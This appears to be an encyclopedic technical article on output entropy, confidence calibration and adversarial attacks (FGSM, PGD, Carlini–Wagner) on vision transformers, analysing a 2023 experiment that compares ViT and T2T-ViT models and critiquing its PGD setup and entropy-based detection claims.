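# Output entropy and over-confidence in vision transformers, with and without adversarial attack

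## Entropy, confidence, calibration and adversarial attack

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for every class it covers, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Two classifiers can pick the right class equally often but distribute their probability very differently. One may give its top class 0.999 for almost every picture, while the other typically gives it 0.7 and spreads the remaining 0.3 over hundreds of other classes. Both kinds occur among vision transformers, a family of image classifiers that has competed with the older convolutional networks since 2020. Researchers who work on the reliability and security of these models want to know what causes the difference, whether a model that puts nearly all its probability on one class assigns that class a higher probability than its accuracy warrants, and how the probabilities change when an attacker tampers with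 the picture.

### From pixels to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ unbounded scores, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, since adding a constant to every logit leaves each $p_k$ unchanged. The logit gap, which is the largest logit minus the second largest, determines the ratio of the top two probabilities but not the top probability itself. A gap of 2.2 makes the top class nine times as probable as the second, which gives it a probability of 0.9 if all other classes have negligible probability. ImageNet, the standard test bed, is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If the other 999 classes are equally probable, the gap has to reach 9.1 for the top class to have the same probability of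 0.9.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers compute logits differently. A convolutional network slides small learned filters over the image, so its early features depend only on neighbouring pixels. The vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020, cuts the image into square patches, for instance 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. Self-attention layers then update every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. A final linear layer computes the logits from one extra token.

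That design does not favour nearby patches, so a ViT has to learn from data what a convolutional network has built in, and it usually needs heavy pre-training to do so. The tokens-to-token ViT (T2T-ViT) of 2021 addresses this by laying its tokens out as a grid, merging overlapping neighbourhoods into new tokens, and repeating the step before the ordinary transformer layers begin. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (Lemarchant, Li and colleagues, 2023), which compares ViT and T2T-ViT under attack, describes this as a convolution-like structure that lets the model train from scratch on ImageNet. Swin, also from 2021, ends in the same softmax as ViT and T2T-ViT but restricts self-attention to small windows of the image. It shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders, and it merges neighbouring patches at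 several depths, which makes the grid coarser.

### Two measures of decisiveness

The simplest summary of an output is its maximum probability, $m = \max_k p_k$, which most papers call the model's confidence. Output entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one class holds all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable. For 1,000 classes, the maximum is $\ln 1000 = 6.91$ nats. The exponential $e^{H}$ is the number of equally likely classes that would produce the same entropy, which gives a rough sense of what a value means. Some authors divide by $\ln K$ to give a scale from 0 to 1, so it is worth checking the unit before comparing values across papers.

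The two measures are related but not interchangeable. Splitting the distribution into the top class and everything else gives

$$H(p) = \underbrace{-m\ln m-(1-m)\ln(1-m)}_{\text{depends on } m \text{ only}} + (1-m)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other classes after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. With 1,000 classes $H_{\text{rest}}$ can lie anywhere from 0 to $\ln 999$, provided $m$ is at least one half.

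| Maximum probability | Entropy, rest on one class (nats) | Entropy, rest even over 999 classes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Two outputs with the same maximum probability of 0.9 can differ in entropy by a factor of three. Entropy and confidence can even rank two outputs in opposite orders. An output of 0.6 and 0.4 on two classes has an entropy of 0.67 nats, less than the 1.02 nats of an output with 0.9 on one class and the rest spread evenly over the other 999. Thompson and Desai (2026), in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, point out the drawback that confidence ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The choice of measure hardly matters for near-one-hot outputs, which put almost all the probability on one class, but it matters a good deal for diffuse outputs,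 which leave substantial probability on other classes.

Lemarchant and colleagues call $H$ the "posterior entropy". Here "posterior" refers to the probability of each class given the image, $p(y \mid x)$, which is how people usually interpret a softmax output. The name can be misread, because in Bayesian statistics "posterior" often means a distribution over the model's parameters given the training data, $p(\theta \mid D)$. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes both distributions. A Bayesian prediction averages the softmax outputs of many parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability, whereas an ordinary trained network has only one setting.

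Suppose two parameter settings fit the training data equally well, but for some photograph one assigns all probability to "wolf" and the other to "husky". Each output has zero entropy, while their average has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The entropy of a single softmax output does not reflect this disagreement, so a low value is not evidence that the training data determined the label.

### Calibration

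A model with low output entropy makes decisive predictions, but it is over-confident only if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. A classifier with an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 98% is decisive but not over-confident. One with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 50% is over-confident, even though its outputs are more diffuse.

Calibration is the agreement between the two. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, among predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct, for every $p$. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right. Real test sets contain few images with exactly the same confidence, so the usual estimate sorts the images into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compares averages. The expected calibration error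 (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $\text{acc}(B_i)$ the share of correct predictions in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_i)$ its average confidence. The score depends somewhat on the number of bins, and on a finite test set even a perfectly calibrated model will usually score a little above zero.

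ECE uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence, so it measures the size of the error but not its direction. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) drop the absolute value and subtract confidence from accuracy, so a positive signed calibration error means under-confidence and a negative one means over-confidence. The sum over bins then reduces to the accuracy on the whole test set minus the average confidence.

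That makes the signed error robust to binning, but it lets errors cancel. For example, a model might have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8 on half the images, and a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.7 on the other half. Its signed error would be zero, but its ECE would be 0.1. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, therefore recommend reading the signed score alongside ECE. If the two are equal in size, the errors in all bins have the same direction. For the top-class prediction, *V-ECE* (2026) separately estimates the over-confident and under-confident parts of the error, which add up to the total. In the example, each part would be 0.05.

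Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It divides all logits by one positive constant $T$ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the output more diffuse and one below 1 makes it sharper, while the order of the classes, and with it the predicted class, stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that the entropy can only move one way. With $\beta = 1/T$,

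$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\text{Var}(z) \le 0$$

where the variance is that of the logit of a class drawn from the model's own output. Entropy therefore rises with temperature for every image whose logits are not all equal, and the maximum probability falls.

Guo and colleagues choose the temperature $T$ on held-out images. In 2017 they measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. A single fitted temperature reduced the ECE to 1.3% and left the error rate at 27.8%. Their networks were typically over-confident, but this can no longer be assumed of networks in general. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites later work in which newer architectures, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

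### Comparing entropy with log-likelihood

Comparing entropy with the error rate does not show whether a model is over-confident. Both should be high on hard images, but they are not supposed to be equal. For example, a two-class model that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 and is right nine times out of ten is calibrated, yet its error rate is 0.10 and its entropy is 0.47 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Thompson and Desai confirmed the problem by simulation. They generated random probability vectors and drew each true label from the corresponding vector, so the predictions were calibrated by construction. As the sample grew from ten thousand to ten million, ECE fell towards zero, while a published score that compares entropy with error rate levelled off above zero.

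Entropy should match the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\ln p_y$ over the test images, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The NLL is also the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training.

The match needs a stronger kind of calibration than the one ECE measures. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, call a model calibrated in the strong sense if the whole vector is right: among images that receive the output (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the three classes really do occur 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Consider all the images that receive some vector $q$. Under strong calibration class $k$ is the correct one in a fraction $q_k$ of them, and each such image contributes $-\ln q_k$ to the loss. The average loss in the group is then

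$$\sum_{k} q_k\,(-\ln q_k) = H(q)$$

and averaging over all groups shows that the expected NLL equals the expected entropy. If the classes instead occur with frequencies $c_k$, the same calculation gives a gap:

$$\text{NLL} - H = \sum_k (c_k - q_k)(-\ln q_k)$$

The gap is positive when classes given a low probability turn out to be correct more often than predicted. Sumler and colleagues propose this gap as a metric, the Entropic Calibration Difference, and read positive values as over-confidence. Its sign is opposite to that of the signed calibration error. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use the same condition for text generators. They call a language model "entropy calibrated" when its entropy equals its log loss, and associate too little entropy with over-confidence.

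Suppose a model classifies ten images, and for each one it assigns probability 0.9 to one class and 0.1 to another. Whenever its prediction is wrong, the correct class is the one it gave 0.1. Its output entropy is 0.325 nats on every image, regardless of how many it classifies correctly.

| Correct out of ten | Confidence | Signed calibration error | Entropy (nats) | NLL (nats) | NLL minus entropy |
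|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.325 | 0.105 | −0.220 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.325 | 0.765 | +0.439 |
| 7, with $T = 2.59$ | 0.7 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |

The first three rows have identical outputs and differ only in accuracy, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them. In the last row, a temperature of 2.59 shrinks the logit gap from 2.20 to 0.85, which lowers the confidence to 0.7. This raises the entropy and lowers the NLL, so the two are now equal.

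The average entropy $\bar H$ and the NLL are always equal at the best temperature. Mattei and Loureiro show that the slope of the NLL with respect to the inverse temperature $\beta$ is $(\text{NLL} - \bar H)/\beta$, which is zero exactly where the two are equal. Guo and colleagues had already plotted this in 2017 for a network on CIFAR-100, where validation entropy and NLL coincide after temperature scaling. Because the NLL is convex in $\beta$, the sign of $\text{NLL} - \bar H$ also shows whether fitting will raise or lower the temperature. If the difference is positive at $T=1$, the fitted temperature will be above 1 and the outputs will become more diffuse.

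The gap is an imperfect measure of over-confidence because it can be positive even when confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a model outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and its top class is correct 60% of the time, but the second class is correct only 10% of the time and the third 30%. Its ECE is zero, but its gap is 0.22 nats, entirely because it ranks the second and third classes in the wrong order. A gap of zero doesn't prove calibration either. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, its cross-entropy loss and entropy are both 6.91 nats whichever class is correct, so the gap is zero. Positive and negative gaps on different images can also cancel, much as they do in the signed error.

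The gap also weights mistakes unequally. An image whose correct class received a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the sum, so a few confident errors can dominate the average, whereas in ECE each counts as one wrong answer in a bin. Sumler and colleagues consider this unequal weighting an advantage because they see over-confidence as the more dangerous failure. It is also a reason to report the gap and the signed calibration error together when comparing two vision transformers.

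### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the alteration. Most experiments apply this limit to the change in each pixel value (the $L_\infty$ norm), with a typical budget of 4 or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Others apply it to the overall Euclidean length of the change (the $L_2$ norm). Except for one attack within AutoAttack, the attacks below assume that the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel.

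The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\bigr)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output, $y$ the correct class and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the most damaging change within the budget, because it moves every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and so many tiny pushes add up.

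Projected gradient descent (PGD) accounts for the nonlinearity of the loss by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step takes a pixel outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the limit. Implementations often start from a random point within the budget. Kim and colleagues used a similar method, iterative FGSM, with ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ each. These steps cannot add up to more than $\epsilon$, so the method needs no correction.

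The Carlini–Wagner attack of 2017 turns the problem around and looks for the smallest change that works. In its common form the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Bigl(z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k,\; -\kappa\Bigr)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, the constant $c$ balances a small change against a successful one, and $\kappa$ sets how far the wrong class must lead. The second term works on logits, so it still gives a useful gradient when the softmax probabilities have rounded to 0 or 1.

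The attacker's objective affects the output entropy. With $\kappa = 0$, the attacker gains nothing by going further once a wrong class ties with the correct one, so the attack tends to end with the top two classes almost tied. An exact tie means a maximum probability of at most 0.5 and an entropy of at least 0.69 nats. PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed and can end with nearly all the probability on a wrong class. If entropy rises under one attack and falls under another, the difference may therefore reflect the attackers' objectives more than any property of the model.

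AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using a loss that does not change when all logits are multiplied by the same constant. The third searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Using different kinds of attack guards against gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker, even though adversarial images exist close by.

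Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Temperature scaling shows that entropy can reveal only so much about it. Dividing the logits by a positive constant can greatly change a model's entropy and ECE, but it changes no predicted class, so the same images within the budget fool the model at every temperature. The temperature can still affect whether a gradient-based attack finds those images. Any real link between low entropy and robustness across models has to come from something that shapes both, such as the training method.

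Adversarial training is the main method that targets robustness directly. Ledda and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f^{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation of each training image, usually with a few steps of PGD, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. An attacker can also target the entropy instead of the label, lowering it so that a human reviewer accepts a doubtful image, or raising it to overload the reviewer with false alarms. Ledda and colleagues use the term "uncertainty span" for the range of entropy values an attacker can reach.

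## ViT and T2T-ViT under three attacks

An experiment that Lemarchant and colleagues presented in February 2023 at a workshop on AI for cyber security shows the contrast between decisive and diffuse vision transformers. They wanted to detect attacked images while the model was running, without access to the originals, and output entropy was one of four quantities they tried. Ordinary ViTs and T2T-ViTs with nearly equal accuracy had very different entropies, and attacks affected the two differently.

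### Five models and seven attack settings

Three of the five models are plain ViTs. ViT-T/16 has 5.7 million parameters, and ViT-S/32 and ViT-S/16 have about 22 million each. T and S stand for tiny and small, and the number is the patch width in pixels. The two T2T-ViTs have 21.5 million parameters each and differ only in how they compute attention while merging tokens. T2T-ViT-t uses ordinary attention, and T2T-ViT-p uses the Performer, an approximation that needs less computation.

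Lemarchant and colleagues name different ViTs in their text, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, where B stands for the larger "base" size. The parameter counts support the table, since *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) lists ViT-B/16 with 87 million parameters, about four times as many as the model in the 2023 table.

The ViTs were pre-trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, whereas T2T-ViT is designed to be trained on ImageNet from scratch. A difference in entropy between the two families could therefore come from the architecture, the training data or the training recipe.

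The test set was a sample of 10,000 of the usual 50,000 ImageNet images. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the FGSM budgets were 0.031 and 0.062, or about 8 and 16 brightness steps out of 255. PGD ran for 40 iterations with smaller budgets of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01. The smallest is about a quarter of one brightness step, so rounding would erase the perturbation if the attacker saved the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the constant $c$ was 0.0001.

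To compare entropies before and after an attack, the researchers sorted them into the same 100 bins and computed the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

$$BC = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \sqrt{h_i\,h'_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the share of clean images in bin $i$ and $h'_i$ the share of attacked images. Identical histograms give 1 and histograms without any overlap give 0. Values close to 1 can hide a considerable change. Suppose there are only two bins, "low" and "high", and an attack moves the split from 90/10 to 60/40. The coefficient is still 0.93.

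It also has no sign, so it cannot show whether entropy rose or fell. Because it compares whole histograms, it would stay at 1 if an attack only swapped the entropies of two images.

### Accuracy under attack

Lemarchant and colleagues report accuracy for one model from each family. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the five most probable.

| Attack | ViT-S/16, top-1 (%) | T2T-ViT-t, top-1 (%) | ViT-S/16, top-5 (%) | T2T-ViT-t, top-5 (%) |
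|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.38 | 81.40 | 96.13 | 95.72 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 24.86 | 26.21 | 94.68 | 92.99 |
| PGD, 0.001 | 51.36 | 44.37 | 86.99 | 80.79 |
| PGD, 0.003 | 20.47 | 22.98 | 71.65 | 60.40 |
| PGD, 0.005 | 11.36 | 17.30 | 60.75 | 49.68 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 6.50 | 12.54 | 46.08 | 37.05 |
| FGSM, 0.031 | 8.94 | 30.84 | 36.31 | 52.80 |
| FGSM, 0.062 | 10.62 | 30.28 | 36.78 | 51.60 |

The two models are equally accurate on clean images. Under attack, T2T-ViT-t has higher top-1 accuracy in six of the seven settings, and the researchers remark that its indecisive outputs do not hurt its performance. The exception is the smallest PGD budget, where ViT-S/16 leads by 7 percentage points. This lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of an accuracy near 50% on 10,000 images is only about half a point.

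The order also reverses in the top-5 columns, where ViT-S/16 leads by 6 to 11 points at every PGD budget. Its correct class therefore tends to stay nearer the top of the ranking after the attack. Rescaling the logits does not change the ranking, so the sharpness or diffuseness of the outputs does not by itself explain either model's top-5 result.

T2T-ViT-t's largest lead, 22 points under FGSM at 0.031, is the least informative. Any perturbation allowed at a budget of 0.01 is also allowed at 0.031. PGD at 0.01 already reduces T2T-ViT-t's accuracy to 12.54%, so the model can be robust on at most 12.54% of the images at 0.031, yet it scores 30.84% under FGSM. For ViT-S/16, the same limit is 6.50%. Because FGSM's single step overshoots, doubling its budget even raises ViT-S/16's accuracy from 8.94% to 10.62%, which could not happen if FGSM always found the worst perturbation.

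*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that, among models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k (about 14 million images), convolutional ResNets resist FGSM better than ViTs do, while ViTs resist PGD better.

### The PGD step size

The PGD results have a separate problem, which is the step size. Lemarchant and colleagues give it as 0.025, which is 2.5 times their largest budget and 25 times their smallest. If that value is correct, every step is more than twice the budget, so it carries a pixel past the limit from any starting point, and PGD then moves the pixel back to the limit. Every pixel with a usable gradient therefore ends each iteration at exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, unless it reaches pure black or white first. The first iteration is FGSM with a small budget, and the other 39 jump between corners of the allowed region without refining the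 result.

The number may instead be a fraction of the budget. Forty steps of $0.025\,\epsilon$ add up to $\epsilon$, a natural setting, but the paper does not state it that way.

Neither reading matches the step size that worked best in other studies. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), Croce and Hein compared steps from $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/75$ on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For per-pixel limits, $\epsilon/10$ did best on average. Their later paper, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), replaces the fixed step with one that starts at $2\epsilon$ and halves when progress stalls. A very large first step is therefore acceptable, but keeping it for all 40 iterations is likely to miss adversarial images.

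A comparison with Shao and colleagues strengthens that suspicion. In 2021, they used the same four budgets and 40 PGD steps on 1,000 images.

| PGD budget | ViT-S/16, Lemarchant and colleagues (%) | T2T-ViT-t, Lemarchant and colleagues (%) | ViT-S/16, Shao and colleagues (%) | T2T-ViT-14, Shao and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.36 | 44.37 | 55.4 | 37.1 |
| 0.003 | 20.47 | 22.98 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
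| 0.005 | 11.36 | 17.30 | 10.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 6.50 | 12.54 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In the 2021 results, the plain ViT leads at every budget. The two studies tested different networks, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Shao and colleagues' ViT-S/16 has 8 layers, 49 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 77.6%, while the later study's version has 12 layers, 22.6 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 81.38%. Their T2T-ViT-14, with 14 layers and 22 million parameters, is much closer in size to the later study's T2T-ViT-t, but its clean accuracy is also lower, at 80.1%.

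Still, one T2T-ViT classifies 12.54% of the images correctly at an attack budget where a very similar model gets none right, which is hard to explain unless the attack on the first model was weaker.

AutoAttack widens the gap, leaving Shao and colleagues' ViT-S/16 with 48.1% accuracy and their T2T-ViT-14 with 12.9% at a budget of 0.001. These figures are 7 points lower than under PGD for the ViT and 24 points lower for the T2T-ViT, so an ordinary PGD attack evidently misses many more adversarial images on the T2T-ViT. Shao and colleagues also found T2T-ViTs more robust to one-step FGSM, as Lemarchant and colleagues did two years later. The small top-1 lead of T2T-ViT-t under PGD in the 2023 table is therefore weak evidence that the diffuse model is more robust.

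### Entropy with and without attack

The entropy histograms of the three ViTs peak close to zero. Lemarchant and colleagues describe these models as "stuck at 0" and add that their outputs stay nearly one-hot under attack. The T2T-ViTs have an entropy of around 2 nats, equivalent to an even choice among seven or eight classes, with a much wider spread. Their outputs become even more diffuse under attack.

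The researchers could not explain the difference. They were puzzled that T2T-ViTs performed at least as well overall despite being much less decisive, and that the ViT had slightly better top-5 accuracy on clean images. A likely cause of the difference is soft targets, training labels that give some probability to classes other than the labelled one.

The supplementary results show that both patterns hold across each family. They also give the Bhattacharyya coefficients between clean and attacked entropies for all five models:

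| Attack | ViT-T/16 | ViT-S/16 | ViT-S/32 | T2T-ViT-t | T2T-ViT-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PGD, 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| PGD, 0.003 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PGD, 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| FGSM, 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FGSM, 0.062 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

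PGD and FGSM shift the entropies of the T2T-ViTs more than those of the ViTs in every row, while the Carlini–Wagner attack affects both families about equally. Small perturbations also change entropy more noticeably than the other three quantities, which measure the image's frequency content, the distances over which attention heads operate, and the similarity between internal layers. For ViT-S/16 under PGD and Carlini–Wagner, the coefficients are between 0.94 and 0.97 for entropy and between 0.98 and 1.00 for the other three.

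Lemarchant and colleagues conclude that the shift in entropy depends on the size of the perturbation, not the success of the attack. This fits the results for ViT-S/16, where the largest FGSM perturbation fools the model less often than the highly successful PGD attack at 0.01 but changes the entropy histogram far more, with a coefficient of 0.85 for FGSM and 0.97 for PGD.

### How entropy rises and falls along an attack

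Consider a model with two classes, and let $g$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the wrong one. This is the logit gap with a sign: it is positive while the model is right and negative once the wrong class leads. The correct class has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and differentiating the entropy gives

$$\frac{dH}{dg} = -g\,p\,(1-p)$$

Entropy peaks at the decision boundary, where $g = 0$ and the two classes tie. An attacker who pushes $g$ down therefore raises the entropy while $g$ is positive and lowers it once $g$ is negative.

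| $g$ | Predicted class | Maximum probability | Entropy (nats) | Loss on the correct class (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | correct | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | correct | 0.982 | 0.090 | 0.018 |
| 2 | correct | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.127 |
| 0 | tie | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −2 | wrong | 0.881 | 0.365 | 2.127 |
| −4 | wrong | 0.982 | 0.090 | 4.018 |
| −8 | wrong | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 8.000 |

The entropy is 0.003 nats at gaps of both 8 and −8, although the model is right in one case and wrong in the other. The loss keeps increasing as the gap falls from 8 to −8, so PGD continues past the boundary. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records 20-step PGD attacks step by step, and the average loss of a conventionally trained network climbs quickly and then levels off.

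With many classes, the attack also widens the lead of whichever wrong class is ahead. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of a wrong class $k$ is that class's own probability, $p_k$, so the leading wrong class receives most of the upward push in the next step. On a model with near-one-hot outputs, this tends to produce another near-one-hot output. If the wrong classes start with similar small probabilities, as they may in a diffuse output, the push spreads over all of them and no single class takes over as quickly. This may be one reason the outputs of attacked T2T-ViTs stay diffuse, although the 2023 experiment did not test it.

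Earlier work had described both halves of the path separately. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that adversarial images are often easy to tell from clean ones when the attack stops at a class probability of about 50%, because the maximum probability on clean images is usually higher. When they forced the attack on CIFAR-10 to end with outputs resembling those for clean images, the quality of the adversarial images declined.

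Smith and Gal, in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018), describe low entropy as a side effect of attacks, since probability taken from the original class has to go to others. The table shows that this is true only beyond the decision boundary, because until then, taking probability from a confident prediction raises entropy.

Far beyond the decision boundary, the entropy hardly changes. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019), Ozbulak and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 adversarial examples and found that the largest logit kept growing with further iterations after the softmax output had settled near 1.

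Newer experiments fit the same account. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares two six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one trained conventionally and one trained by reinforcement learning. Attacks tend to make the first network give confident wrong answers, such as the paper's example of output probabilities (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), which have an entropy of 0.11 nats. The second network has small gradients, so each attack step changes its logits less, and its wrong answers look more like (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), with an entropy of 1.09 nats. High entropy on a misclassified image can therefore mean that the attack made slow progress. This may apply to the T2T-ViTs, on which PGD seems to have been less effective than it could have been.

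*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) compares nine attacks and finds that PGD and three other iterative methods produce entropy distributions close to those of clean images. It measures the entropy of the model's confidence as a mask slides over the image, so the result is related evidence rather than a replication.

### Perturbation size or attack success

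The two-class path suggests a different interpretation of the 2023 coefficients. If an attack pushes most images well past the decision boundary, the entropy histogram should return to roughly its original shape. The distortion should be greatest when the attack leaves many images nearly tied between the two classes.

Under PGD, the coefficient for ViT-S/16 falls from 0.96 at a budget of 0.001 to 0.94 at 0.003, then rises to 0.97 at 0.01, where the attack succeeds most often. The other two ViTs show the same pattern. The differences are small but probably real, because sampling noise with 10,000 images and 100 bins should be only a few thousandths.

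These results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that entropy tracks perturbation size. On the ViTs, a tenfold increase in the PGD budget does not make attacked images easier to distinguish from clean ones. On the T2T-ViTs, attacked images are easiest to distinguish at the smallest of the four budgets, with coefficients of 0.90 and 0.89. Lemarchant and colleagues call PGD attacks with very small budgets undetectable, which is too strong for these two models, although coefficients this high do not provide a usable detector.

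The claim about size holds within FGSM, where doubling the budget lowers the coefficient for all five models. Beyond that, it depends on comparing FGSM with the other attacks. The largest perturbations in the histograms all came from FGSM, so this comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of method. FGSM takes one long step in a direction computed at the original image and cannot then push a wrong class further ahead, so it may leave many outputs with no class clearly ahead, whatever the budget. Alternatively, a large perturbation may take the image so far from ordinary photographs that the model becomes uncertain. Smith and Gal expect entropy to rise for such inputs.

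Comparing PGD at 0.031 with FGSM at 0.031 would separate these explanations. The ViTs' entropy under PGD should be almost the same as on clean images if the method matters most, and close to the FGSM result if size matters most. Lemarchant and colleagues ran PGD at 0.031 and 0.062 for their attention distance plots, but only up to 0.01 for their entropy histograms.

### What a peak at zero leaves open

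A histogram that peaks at zero can still have an average well above zero if it has a long tail. The count axis for ViT-S/16 is marked at 0 and 2,000, which suggests that no bar reaches 4,000 of the 10,000 images. The 100 bins cover about 7 nats, so each bar is about 0.07 nats wide. Most of the model's outputs would then have an entropy above 0.07 nats, despite the phrase "stuck at 0".

The Carlini–Wagner result supports the same conclusion, but only if the attack always stops just past the decision boundary. The attack reduces the accuracy of ViT-S/16 from 81.38% to 24.86% but hardly affects its top-5 accuracy, as one would expect if it stops there. If it always does, at least 56% of the attacked outputs are near-ties, with an entropy of about 0.69 nats or more. For the coefficient to be as high as 0.95, roughly a quarter of the clean outputs must already have been in that range.

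Even outputs that really are close to zero need not be over-confident. Entropy is the average of $-\ln p_k$, and no term in that average is smaller than $-\ln m$, where $m$ is the maximum probability. This gives

$$m \ge e^{-H}$$

An entropy of at most 0.07 nats guarantees a confidence of at least 0.93. Confidence that high may well be justified for easy photographs. Lemarchant and colleagues do not report average confidence, calibration error, or accuracy by entropy.

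An entropy of 2 nats constrains confidence even less. With 1,000 classes, the maximum probability could be as low as 0.14, if the probability is spread evenly over seven or eight classes, or as high as 0.785, if the remainder is spread evenly over the other 999. T2T-ViT-t is right on 81.40% of clean images, so it could be severely under-confident or nearly calibrated, and we can't tell which from the histogram alone.

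Over-confidence is clearer on attacked images, at least for the ViTs. Under PGD at 0.01, ViT-S/16 classifies only 6.50% of images correctly. If half of its outputs had an entropy below 0.69 nats, each of those would have a confidence of at least 0.5, so the average confidence over all images would be at least 0.25, about four times the accuracy. The reported near-one-hot outputs would put that average much higher. For T2T-ViT-t, whose accuracy under the same attack is 12.54%, an entropy of 2 nats or more is compatible with anything from good calibration to severe over-confidence.

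## Training targets and the entropy they produce

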